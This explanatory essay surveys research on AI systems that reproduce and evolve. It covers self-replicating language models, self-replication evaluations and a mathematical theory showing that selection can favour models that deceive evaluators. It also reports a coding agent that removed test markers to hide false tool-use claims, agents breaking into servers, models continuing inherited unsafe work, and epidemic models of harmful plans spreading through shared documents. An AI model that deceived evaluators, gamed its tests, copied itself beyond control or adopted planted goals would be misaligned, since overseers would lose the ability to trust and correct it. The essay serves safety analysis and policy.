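In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that testers will increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, because the systems are too complex to inspect. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, but a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce about ten failures a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the reply, Boudry concedes the risk but again points to breeders who knew nothing about genes. However,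 dog breeders could tolerate rare mistakes because a dangerous dog, unlike an AI model, does not exist in a million identical copies.

He also denies that more capable systems are harder to control, citing chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without trying to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is poor evidence about an agent that can write software and use other computers.

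Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, which could help a system acquire further abilities, including reproduction. Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kinds of stories they learned from human text. In his view, deception in the biological sense must help the deceiver survive or reproduce, and it does neither for a released model. That is a fair objection to calling the model's behaviour evolved, but deception can still affect which models developers keep and build on, as it did in Eicher's simulation. Boudry expects companies to retrain models that deceive, but they would first have to discover the deception.

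#### Would feral AI be a catastrophe?

Even if AI systems start reproducing in the wild, Boudry expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. He compares them to computer viruses, some of which alter their own code to avoid detection. For decades, defenders have updated their software before a new virus could infect every computer, and neither side has won for good. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

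Computer viruses are the best available precedent for AI that reproduces without human control, but people write most of the important improvements to viruses. Their history therefore mainly shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers. An AI that found new weaknesses by itself might force defenders to respond much faster, although they could use AI too and would probably have more computing power.

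Boudry also observes that parasites, which depend on their hosts, rarely wipe them out. Competitors lack that dependence, and he acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction. As long as AI depends on people for chips and electricity, it would resemble a parasite in this respect, which is a reason to doubt that it would exterminate humanity. Parasites can still do their hosts a great deal of harm, however.

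#### Precaution and its costs

Müller and colleagues answer the charge of exaggeration by citing the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations agreement on the environment, stated that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could destroy society.

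Boudry objects that precaution can also lead to deaths. In 2021, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he accepts that a sufficiently terrible and irreversible risk could justify giving up large benefits.

The Rio wording already requires measures to be cost-effective. That favours a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry supports and which has few obvious drawbacks. Müller and colleagues go further and recommend central human control over all AI reproduction, which must be "absolute and complete" according to the HUN-REN article. This would be hard to combine with freely downloadable models, since anyone who has the file can copy it. Müller and colleagues' rule of preparing for the worst case does not help decide whether so large a restriction is justified. That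 requires estimating how likely and how near the danger is, which the two sides dispute.

The analogy Müller and colleagues draw with COVID-19, as they later explained it, concerns regulation, so it offers no evidence about timing. Their April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while people have always controlled AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which new animal diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

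### Language models that reproduce

As evidence that the threat is near, the reply cites two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. It concedes that this ability did not evolve, but argues that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. But Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a system that copies its weights exactly introduces no variation, so a population of its copies can't evolve.

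Arend Hintze, a researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, built small language models that reproduce with errors. Each parent passes its offspring a text of 1,791 characters, which Hintze calls the genome. The genome contains the program that builds and trains a new model, and it is also that model's only training text. The new model learns to output the genome, and its output becomes the genome of the next generation. Software that Hintze calls "the box" runs each step and keeps the models from reaching other computers.

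Offspring vary because a language model samples each character at random, weighted by the probabilities it has learned. Even a model that has memorised the text well occasionally produces a wrong character. In the first three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies, which corresponds to roughly one error in 5,000 characters.

All the offspring with errors failed to reproduce, because nearly the whole text was program code and a single wrong character can break a program. In one case, an error in a file name prevented the box from finding the finished model. Hintze then added comments, which are lines the computer ignores when running the program. A changed word in a comment did no damage, and all 20 of the mutant's children inherited it.

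#### What selection improved

To see whether selection could improve such a model, Hintze started with one that copied itself badly. He stored settings such as the size of its network in 48 comment lines, so that errors there could change the model without breaking it. In each generation, each of 100 models could use 40 trillion calculations. The first model needed 15.6 trillion for its own training and 1 trillion for each offspring, so it could produce 24. Only about 5.5% of them were exact copies.

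After 16 generations, the figure was 92%. Two mutations accounted for most of the difference, one that widened the network and one that made it learn faster. Every working model in the last generation had inherited both. Models that copied themselves more accurately left more working offspring, without Hintze scoring any of them on accuracy.

In an earlier version, he had selected models only for how fast they reproduced. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took over because it reproduced so quickly. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

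Another experiment followed a single line of descent, in which each genome included instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A program kept the child with the best score at each step, and the score was perfect after 107 steps, or 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. Content that did not affect selection decayed. One lineage started with 100 facts and could answer only 84 of the questions about them after 300 steps. If large models evolved in a similar way, safety rules that gave no advantage in copying might decay too, even without selection against them.

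#### How perfect copying ends evolution

Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome. Each model produced a program that copied its weights with small random changes. Models that scored higher in the same game were more likely to become parents of the next generation. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out because harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve other populations stopped changing because an error turned the instruction that mutated the weights into a comment.

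Lineages without mutation have an advantage because none of their children is born with a fatal error. If mutation killed one child in eleven, a lineage that never mutated would leave 10% more working copies than its rivals. That is the same advantage that took 48 generations to raise a type from 1% of a population to half. Selection also lowers mutation rates in living things, but they cannot copy DNA without any errors. A language model's mutation rate can reach zero, and from then on its lineage can no longer adapt.

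This makes evolution through random changes to weights look unlikely, at least in the kinds of model that Hintze tested. But AI could still evolve in other ways. Agents could copy their weights exactly and still pass on different prompts, memories or tools, and the arithmetic market showed that prompts alone can provide enough variation for selection. Hintze also suggests, but did not test, that a model could copy its weights and then train the copy on an inherited text that varies.

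Hintze tested whether a larger model could reproduce by teaching. The parent, Qwen3-0.6B, has 600 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It generated text, and a new model trained on that text for two to three days on a single graphics processor. The child learned the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat chance by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze estimates that producing 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. That puts the experiment out of reach for an amateur, but with 100 cards it would take about 16 days.

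He considers small models the more immediate concern because they can already evolve cheaply for a narrow task, and that task could be harmful. Five of nine leading language models wrote a working genome when he asked for one, but none of the smaller models he ran on his own computers did.

### Could a copy survive by itself?

Hintze's models had free electricity and a program that kept them running. An AI system outside human control would have to get computing power, obtain its own weights, install them elsewhere and keep the copies running. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of these tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

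These figures come from controlled settings, where the UK AI Security Institute replaces services such as payment processors with simulations if it can. According to the institute, a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that passes them all may still be unable to do so. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time, but it might get many attempts if nobody noticed the failures.

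One of the two experiments cited in the reply, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), gives newer figures for a longer chain of steps, from breaking into a computer to starting a working copy there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. In one run with a smaller model from Alibaba, copies spread through servers in four countries. The computers had deliberately weak security, so success rates would probably be lower against well-defended ones. The tasks also differed from the institute's, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

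Both sets of results concern what models can do when someone gives them the task. The trade association techUK noted in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that skills related to self-replication were increasing, but that there was no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, so harmful behaviour that nobody asked for has now occurred. For AI systems to evolve, however, their copies would also have to last long enough to make further copies, and differ in ways that their successors inherit.

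### Measurable thresholds

Regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios unless they can tell which one a system is in. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter also published in *PNAS* in July, proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks for five properties in the whole system around a model. The table applies this list to two of the experiments.

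| Property | Arithmetic market | Hintze's first evolving population |
|---|---|---|
| creates new copies by itself | no, a program did it | partly, with the box running each step |
| passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | yes, prompts | yes, the genome |
| has a source of variation | yes, rewritten prompts | yes, copying errors |
| faces selection | yes, through bankruptcy | yes, through the number of working offspring |
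| has access to the outside world | no | no |

Both experiments contain inheritance, variation and selection, but neither system could act outside the laboratory. Many commercial agents can use browsers and cloud services but cannot copy themselves independently. The two kinds of system are starting to become less distinct. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

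Müller and colleagues argued that regulators should treat some altered models as genetic material. These include adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine several models. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of these altered models, as well as of prompts, memories and tools. An investigator who found a dangerous trait in one agent could then trace its relatives. Before release, developers would have to show that an agent can't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They would also have to run it in a sandbox, keep independent logs of risky actions, make every variant revocable and pass shutdown tests set in advance.

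Inspectors could check most of these conditions, which are prohibitions and precautions, but none of them measures evolvability. A numerical threshold could be a reproduction number, R, of 1, where R is the average number of working copies that an agent leaves in a sealed test network before anyone stops it. A second test could measure how many of the differences between copies are passed on to the next generation of copies. Neither test would cover an amateur who alters a downloaded model and keeps no records, so the rules for such models would have to apply to the companies that rent out computing power.

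## A mathematical theory of AI systems that design their successors

Hintze's small language models changed through random copying errors. A more capable AI could design its successor and change any part of it in a single generation. In April 2026, Harris, of University College London, published a mathematical theory of how such AIs would evolve if people decided which of them received computing power. Hendrycks had argued in words that selection would favour deceptive AI. Harris proves that it does under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet.

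### Fisher's theorem and how mutation breaks it

The theory starts from the Price equation, which Hendrycks also cited. If the trait in question is fitness itself and every copy is exact, the term for changes during copying is zero and only the selection term remains. This is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930:

change in mean fitness = Var(f)/f̄

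Here f is fitness, f̄ is its mean and Var(f) is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall. It stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit.

Suppose people judge four equally common AI designs. Each design's fitness is its usefulness (1 or 2) plus its skill at deceiving the judges (0 or 1).

| Usefulness | Deception | Fitness | Share before copying | Share after one round |
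|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 37.5% |

Mean fitness starts at 2, and the shares in the last column give a new mean of 2.25. Fisher's theorem gives the same increase. The squared distances from the initial mean are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the variance is 0.5, and dividing it by the mean of 2 gives a rise of 0.25.

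The covariance between fitness and deception is the average of their product, 1.25, minus the product of their averages, 1, which gives 0.25. In the Price equation, this is divided by the mean fitness of 2, so mean deception rises by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.625. The table gives the same figure, since the two deceptive designs now make up 25% and 37.5% of the population. Mean usefulness also rises by 0.125, from 1.5 to 1.625, so half of the gain in mean fitness comes from deception. After ten rounds, 97% of the population would be both useful and deceptive.

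Now suppose that copying errors turn a fraction m of all copies into the worst design, which has a fitness of 1. Selection still raises mean fitness to 2.25, but the faulty copies then lower it by 1.25m. If m is 0.3, the mean is 1.875 after the round, which is lower than before it. Mean fitness falls over the round whenever more than a fifth of the copies are faulty.

Mutation can also change which type wins. A type of moderate fitness whose mutants do nearly as well can beat a fitter type whose mutants do badly, an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest". In Harris's version with two traits, a type with a peak fitness of 3 grows by a factor of 1.15 per generation if a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide. With mutations of the same size, a type with a peak fitness of 2 and a peak ten times as wide grows by a factor of 1.81. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the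 effect.

### A one-way tree of programs

Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible. An AI that redesigns itself could produce a successor with almost nothing in common with its parent, and the lineage would be very unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with an infinite tree. The first program is the root, each branch leads to a possible successor, and no path leads back. The tree can be treated as infinite in practice because the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

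Each program has some probability of proposing each possible successor. People do not control these design probabilities, which follow from the program's code, but they do control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing resources they give to a program's descendants. They might base that decision on how well the program does a job, or on their impression after talking to it.

Human control over fitness doesn't guarantee progress. If each program can design only one successor, and that successor is slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero because the people handing out computing power have nothing better to choose. Harris points out that a capable AI might design worse successors because a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

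To capture long-term success, he defines the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run:

g = lim (f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s grows

In this formula, f̄₀ is the fitness of the program itself, f̄₁ is the mean fitness of its immediate successors, and so on. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage is ahead by 3 to 2 after two generations, but B's is ahead by 512 to 3 after ten. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so comparing only the initial fitness of the two programs would give the wrong prediction about which lineage does better in the long run.

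A descendant's lineage exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects its most successful branch. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two possible successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 0.5, and each later step changes it by half as much as the one before. A lineage that always improves approaches a fitness of 2, while one that starts with a step down cannot get above 1. Each step down permanently lowers the maximum fitness a lineage can approach, so lineages that have taken one gradually disappear from the population.

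### What locked copies guarantee

Harris needs a further condition, which he calls η-locking, to prove that fitness rises to its highest possible level. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that every program has at least that probability of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. In the table, f* is the highest fitness that the tree allows, or the limit that fitness approaches.

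| Condition | What Harris proves |
|---|---|
| neither condition | fitness can rise, fluctuate or fall to zero |
| η-preservation, with a limit on fitness | average growth per generation is at least ηf* in the long run, but mean fitness can keep fluctuating |
| η-locking, with a limit on fitness | mean fitness approaches f*, and almost every program ends up close to it |
| η-locking, without a limit on fitness | mean fitness repeatedly passes any level one cares to name, but many programs can still have a fitness of zero |

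The third result follows from comparing growth rates. Locked copies of a program whose fitness is near f* multiply by nearly f* in each generation. Unlocked programs lose at least a fraction η of their successors to locking, so they can multiply by at most (1 − η)f*. If η is 1%, the best unlocked programs fall behind the best locked ones by about 1% per generation, and the gap becomes very large over several hundred generations.

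Almost every program in the final population is therefore a locked copy that no longer designs anything new, much as some of Hintze's populations stopped evolving once copying became perfect. The few unlocked programs can still discover better designs, and locked copies of those designs then replace the older copies.

Developers could approximate locking by keeping every model they build, since they can copy its weights exactly. But the theorem also requires that a locked copy's fitness never change. A real model becomes less useful when customers want something else, and a model that deceives people loses its advantage once they learn to recognise the deception.

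### Why unbounded losses matter

High fitness is good for people only if the programs that people reward are also the ones that benefit them. Harris allows programs of the same fitness to differ in benefit and calculates the average benefit at each fitness level. If that average changes smoothly with fitness and is bounded above and below, then under η-locking with bounded fitness, the expected benefit approaches the average benefit at f*.

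Without a limit on losses, this result no longer holds. Suppose that a normal program is worth 1 and that one program in a million is harmful. If each harmful program does 1,000 units of damage, the average benefit falls by only about 0.001. If each does 10 million units, the average falls to about −9. Even if the share of harmful programs shrinks with every generation, the damage they do can outweigh all the benefits if it has no limit.

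The model also averages over the population, which can hide a growing danger. When a single program could cause a disaster, the number of harmful programs matters more than their share. If the share halves in each generation while the total number of programs grows tenfold, the number of harmful programs grows fivefold.

### When selection favours deception

Harris generalises the case of the four designs. He assumes that fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, he proves that both contributions approach their highest reachable values. The condition that guarantees the best results when people judge AIs correctly therefore also guarantees the most deception when AIs can fool people.

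The theorem depends on both assumptions about deception. If no design could be both useful and deceptive, the table of four designs would lose its last row. The honest, useful design and the deceptive, useless one would then share the highest fitness, 2, and each would end up with half the population. Deception also loses if people catch it often enough, as in the example of the two assistants that competed for buyers, so the theorem applies only where deception raises fitness on balance.

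### Can objective tests solve the problem?

Harris provisionally suggests that people should choose which AIs reproduce by testing the AIs on a well-defined computational task, not by human judgement. The fitness of each of the four designs would then be its usefulness alone. After one round, mean usefulness would rise to 1.67, slightly more than under human judges. Mean deception would stay at 0.5, because the test would no longer favour deceptive designs but would not select against them either.

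AI systems can also game the test. Suppose the second column of the table with the four designs showed skill at exploiting flaws in the test. The numbers would be the same, so mean skill at gaming the test would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. Harris acknowledges this problem, which AI researchers call reward hacking, but does not model it separately. He claims only that an automated test would not specifically promote deceiving human evaluators.

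Even that narrower claim is doubtful. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that breeds coding agents. One of its tests checked whether agents had falsely claimed to have used tools. A descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect this. No human judge was involved, but the change hid misconduct and would also have misled anyone who later relied on the same markers.

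People could inspect the highest-scoring programs for such tricks. But if programs that fail inspection leave no descendants, selection again favours programs that deceive people. Inspectors would be harder to fool if they also looked at how a program got its score.

Objective tests work best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof that a computer can verify. They are harder to write for legal advice or for honesty in a long conversation. Harris also recommends limiting how much fitness a program can gain, which a test with a maximum score would do. But once most programs get full marks, the test no longer distinguishes the good ones from the rest.

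### What Harris's model leaves out

In Harris's model, AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another. They also cannot change how they design successors after observing other AIs or people, and people do not respond to the AIs' behaviour. These omissions could make the model too optimistic, because AIs that communicated could share a successful form of deception, or too pessimistic, because people who noticed the deception could make their tests stricter.

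The tree also rules out merging code from two programs or reusing part of an older one, both of which developers do all the time. A program that borrowed a component from a rival would have two parents, and the tree allows only one.

The equations also follow average shares, which is reasonable for a very large population, but a developer choosing among five candidate models could lose the best one by chance. Finally, the theorems describe what happens eventually, not how many generations it takes, so they are consistent with deception becoming common within a year or a century.

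### How much faster is directed evolution?

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed the question of speed using a model that Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo had published in 2011. In that model, individuals choose between two actions, and the environment determines which action succeeds in each generation. For example, a plant's seeds might sprout either early or late. In a wet year only the early ones leave offspring, and in a dry year only the late ones do.

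If 60% of years are wet, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60% of its seeds sprouting early, which matches the probability of a wet year. A lineage whose seeds all sprouted early would die out in the first dry year, because all its members face the same weather.

Lo and Zhao measure how badly a lineage is adapted by its growth regret, the growth it loses by behaving differently from this optimum. If p is the probability of a wet year and f is the fraction of seeds that sprout early, then:

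growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, growth regret is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the probability of the first state, here a wet year, rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already follows the new optimal behavior, and the rest still follow the old one. Lo and Zhao then compare three ways the population can adapt. The second is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

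| Mechanism | What happens to the poorly adapted lineage | Rate at which regret shrinks | Generations until regret falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | it keeps its behaviour, and the adapted lineage gradually replaces it | 2Δ = 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | learning closes 10% of the gap in each generation, and offspring inherit the improvement | −2 ln(1 − λ) = 0.21 | 22 |
| agent-directed | it first tries a new variant, which closes between 0% and 50% of the gap, and then learns as above | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G = 0.82 | 6.2 |

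Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour, λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes, and G is the average gain from trying variants. The rates apply in the long run. Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because well-adapted individuals are rare at first. Making them ten times rarer would add about 28 generations to Darwinian evolution but barely affect the other two mechanisms.

Learning speeds up adaptation only if it is fast enough. In this example, it has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation to adapt the population faster than Darwinian evolution in the long run. With λ at 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reduce regret to 1%, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution. Slow learning improves the poorly adapted lineage just enough to keep it from being replaced, so the population keeps a mediocre behaviour for longer.

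The advantage of agent-directed evolution over Lamarckian evolution follows largely from the model's assumptions. The agent learns exactly as it does in Lamarckian evolution, then takes an extra step. In the basic model this step always goes in the right direction, but a real attempt to improve an AI can make it worse. The agent can also produce several variants and keep the best, but with a limit of 50% per variant the benefit soon levels off. Five variants reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and ten reduce it to 3.9.

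Producing variants also takes computing power, which a count of generations does not measure. Lo and Zhao show that an agent trying to adapt with as little computing power as possible would produce fewer variants when each could close only a small part of the gap, so it might search less on harder problems. Their model keeps the speed of learning and the reach of each variant fixed across generations, so it omits the feedback that worries many people about self-improving AI, in which a better system is also better at making improvements.

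#### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with a mistaken idea of the best behaviour. They prove that the agent approaches the evaluator's target as quickly as it would approach the right one. Producing more variants speeds this up but does not correct the mistake.

Suppose the best behaviour is still 0.6 but the evaluator aims for 0.7. Starting from 0.4, the agent would pass 0.6 after about three generations and keep moving towards 0.7. Its scores would improve throughout, but its real performance would first improve and then get worse. Someone who checked the results only during the first few generations would conclude that the evaluator was working well.

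In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection eventually repairs the damage, because reproduction depends on the real environment and not on the evaluator. But the well-adapted lineage would grow only about 2.3% faster per generation than the misdirected one, so it would need roughly 400 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

Harris's model contains no such correction, because the evaluators themselves do the selecting. Companies are probably somewhere in between. A developer that relies on a flawed test may lose customers when its product fails, but only if the customers notice and a better product is available.

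### How much of AI research do AIs do?

Harris assumes that AIs design their successors and that people only hand out the computing power. The first assumption is so far only partly true. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (published 18 November 2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

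Anthropic rates AI involvement in its AI research and development on a scale from none to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not reach full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

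AI's role looks larger when measured by its share of code. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a Business Standard article on the company's filing for a stock market listing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. But this share doesn't measure how much of the design Claude decides, since a person who specifies every detail of a program is still its designer even if Claude writes the code.

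Where the main ideas came from is closer to what Harris means by design. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports what OpenAI's researchers said about the origin of the ideas behind two recent models. The researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said that his or her main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

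In Harris's terms, people and AIs currently determine the design probabilities together. His theorems would still hold if those probabilities were fixed, whoever determined them. But developers react to how models behave. If they discovered that a model deceived its evaluators, they could train the next one differently, which would alter the design probabilities as well as the allocation of computing power. The theory will fit better if developers increasingly accept AI-written changes that they don't fully understand.

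People also still set much of the pace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an internal Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The length of one of Lo and Zhao's generations therefore depends partly on how quickly people review the work, which makes it hard to convert generations into months.

All these figures come from the developers themselves. Anthropic based its index on internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of its agents' improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents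 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that more research activity does not by itself mean faster scientific progress.

The companies also have reasons to present these numbers favourably. Anthropic told potential investors that using Claude to build the next Claude strengthens its leading position. Measurement error alone probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but an outside group using its own definition of leading a task could arrive at a figure quite different from 26%.

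## Epidemic models of harmful behaviour spreading between AI agents

Harris's theory leaves out communication between AI systems, which is the starting point for epidemic models. Such models predate today's agents. *Agent Smith*, a 2024 study, simulated harmful behaviour passing between pairs of agents in populations of up to one million.

### The basic equations

The standard model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered individuals. A susceptible AI agent is working normally. An infected one is following an unsafe plan and can pass it on, and a recovered one has dropped the plan and will not take it up again. If S, I and Rec are the shares of the population in these groups, they change as follows:

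dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dRec/dt = γI

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a group grows or shrinks. The transmission rate β is the number of agents that one infected agent would infect per hour if all the others were susceptible. (In the race game, β stood for the strength of imitation.) It rises with the number of agents that read a message or shared file, and with the chance that a reader adopts the plan. The recovery rate γ is the number of recoveries per hour divided by the number of infected agents. It rises if agents notice their own mistakes sooner or people shut the agents down sooner. The product SI appears because a new infection needs both a susceptible agent and an infected one.

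Suppose that β is 0.3 per hour and γ is 0.15 per hour. An infected agent then stays infected for 1/0.15 = 6.7 hours on average and at first infects 0.3 × 6.7 = 2 others, so the reproduction number R, which equals β/γ, is 2. Infections grow while βS is greater than γ, which here means while more than half of the agents are susceptible. The outbreak would therefore never grow if half were immune from the start.

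If nobody is immune and one agent in 1,000 is infected, the number of infected agents at first doubles every 4.6 hours. It peaks after about 45 hours, when 15% of the agents are infected and 35% have recovered. The outbreak does not end there, because the infected 15% go on infecting others while they recover. The total share z that ever becomes infected satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

For R = 2, z is about 80%. Monitoring that doubled the recovery rate to 0.3, or halving the number of messages that agents read from one another, would lower R to 1 and stop the outbreak from growing.

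Lasting immunity is a doubtful assumption for AI agents, since an agent that drops an unsafe plan may encounter it again in the next message. If recovered agents immediately become susceptible again, the outbreak persists and the infected fraction settles at 1 − γ/β. With the same values of β and γ as before, this is half of the agents.

### From one mistake to many

Wu and colleagues, who treat each working session of an agent as the individual, divide a collective loss of control into mutation, contagion and recovery. A mutation occurs when a session with a legitimate task comes up with an unsafe plan by itself, for example to obtain restricted answers instead of solving the problem. The model's weights stay the same. If the chance of this is p per decision, and the agents make M independent decisions, the chance of at least one mutation is:

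1 − (1 − p)^M

If p, the chance of a mutation per decision, is one in 100,000, an agent that makes 100 decisions has a 0.1% chance of a mutation, but a group that makes 100,000 decisions has a 63% chance. A developer could therefore test a few agents, find nothing, and still see a first case soon after release. These figures assume that decisions are independent, but agents often share a model and a prompt, so their failures can come in clusters.

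Wu and colleagues add an exposed group to the basic model, for sessions that have received an unsafe plan but not acted on it. They also let recovered sessions become susceptible again. When all sessions are alike, their threshold for control is R = 1, with:

R = d × q

Here d is the average number of sessions to which an infected session passes its plan before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. Below the threshold of R = 1, each mutation leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. This average is 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, so a company whose incidents involved more and more agents would have a warning that R was approaching 1. Above the threshold, an outbreak can spread through much of the population.

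The mutation rate p does not appear in the formula for R, so training agents to invent fewer unsafe plans would make outbreaks rarer but not smaller. To make them smaller, developers have to reduce contact between agents, make agents less willing to adopt each other's plans, or shorten the time an infected agent stays active.

An epidemic model of a system that combines several AI models needs a separate average number of new infections for each pairing of source and recipient model. Suppose each infected session of model A infects three sessions of model B and none of A, while each infected session of B infects an average of 0.5 sessions of A and none of B. One infected A session then leads to an average of 1.5 infected A sessions two steps later. R is therefore √1.5, or about 1.22, per step, and the behaviour can spread because R is above 1. A developer who tested either model only with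 copies of itself would find no spread.

### Testing contact and adoption separately

Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups that researchers use to test agents, to find out whether supposedly separate agents could be in contact. In one set-up, two agents' environments shared a network by default, and a program in one environment could read a file from the other. The transfer failed when they disabled the recipient's network, and it also failed in another set-up that gave each environment its own network. Wu and colleagues had supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that a path existed but not that an agent would have found it.

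The study measured adoption of harmful behaviour in 20 scenarios, including software releases, refunds and medical communication. Each model was given every scenario three times: as a legitimate task, as a direct request to do something prohibited, and as another agent's half-finished unsafe work to continue. An agent counted as harmful only if a protected log recorded it carrying out the prohibited action.

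| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Whether a model refuses a harmful request is evidently a poor predictor of how it treats the same goal presented as work in progress. For DeepSeek, nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful and none changed the other way. For Qwen, two became harmful and one became harmless, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

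The experiment had only one run per scenario and condition, so it can't show how rare mutations are. Even if a model does no harm in 20 comparable tasks, its true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 14%. Subtracting the last column from 100% doesn't give a recovery rate either, because runs without harm include refusals, failed attempts and runs that ended without a result. When Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek only part of the unsafe work, it did no harm in any of 60 runs, but it never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

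The experiment therefore gives a rough value for q but none for d.

### Measured spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Cambridge and other institutions, followed harmful behaviour through whole chains of agents. The researchers simulated groups of people who each had a personal AI assistant. The assistants had private memories and never contacted each other, but their users exchanged documents and had the assistants read and write them. An attacker's goal could pass from a document into an assistant's memory, and from there into documents the assistant wrote later.

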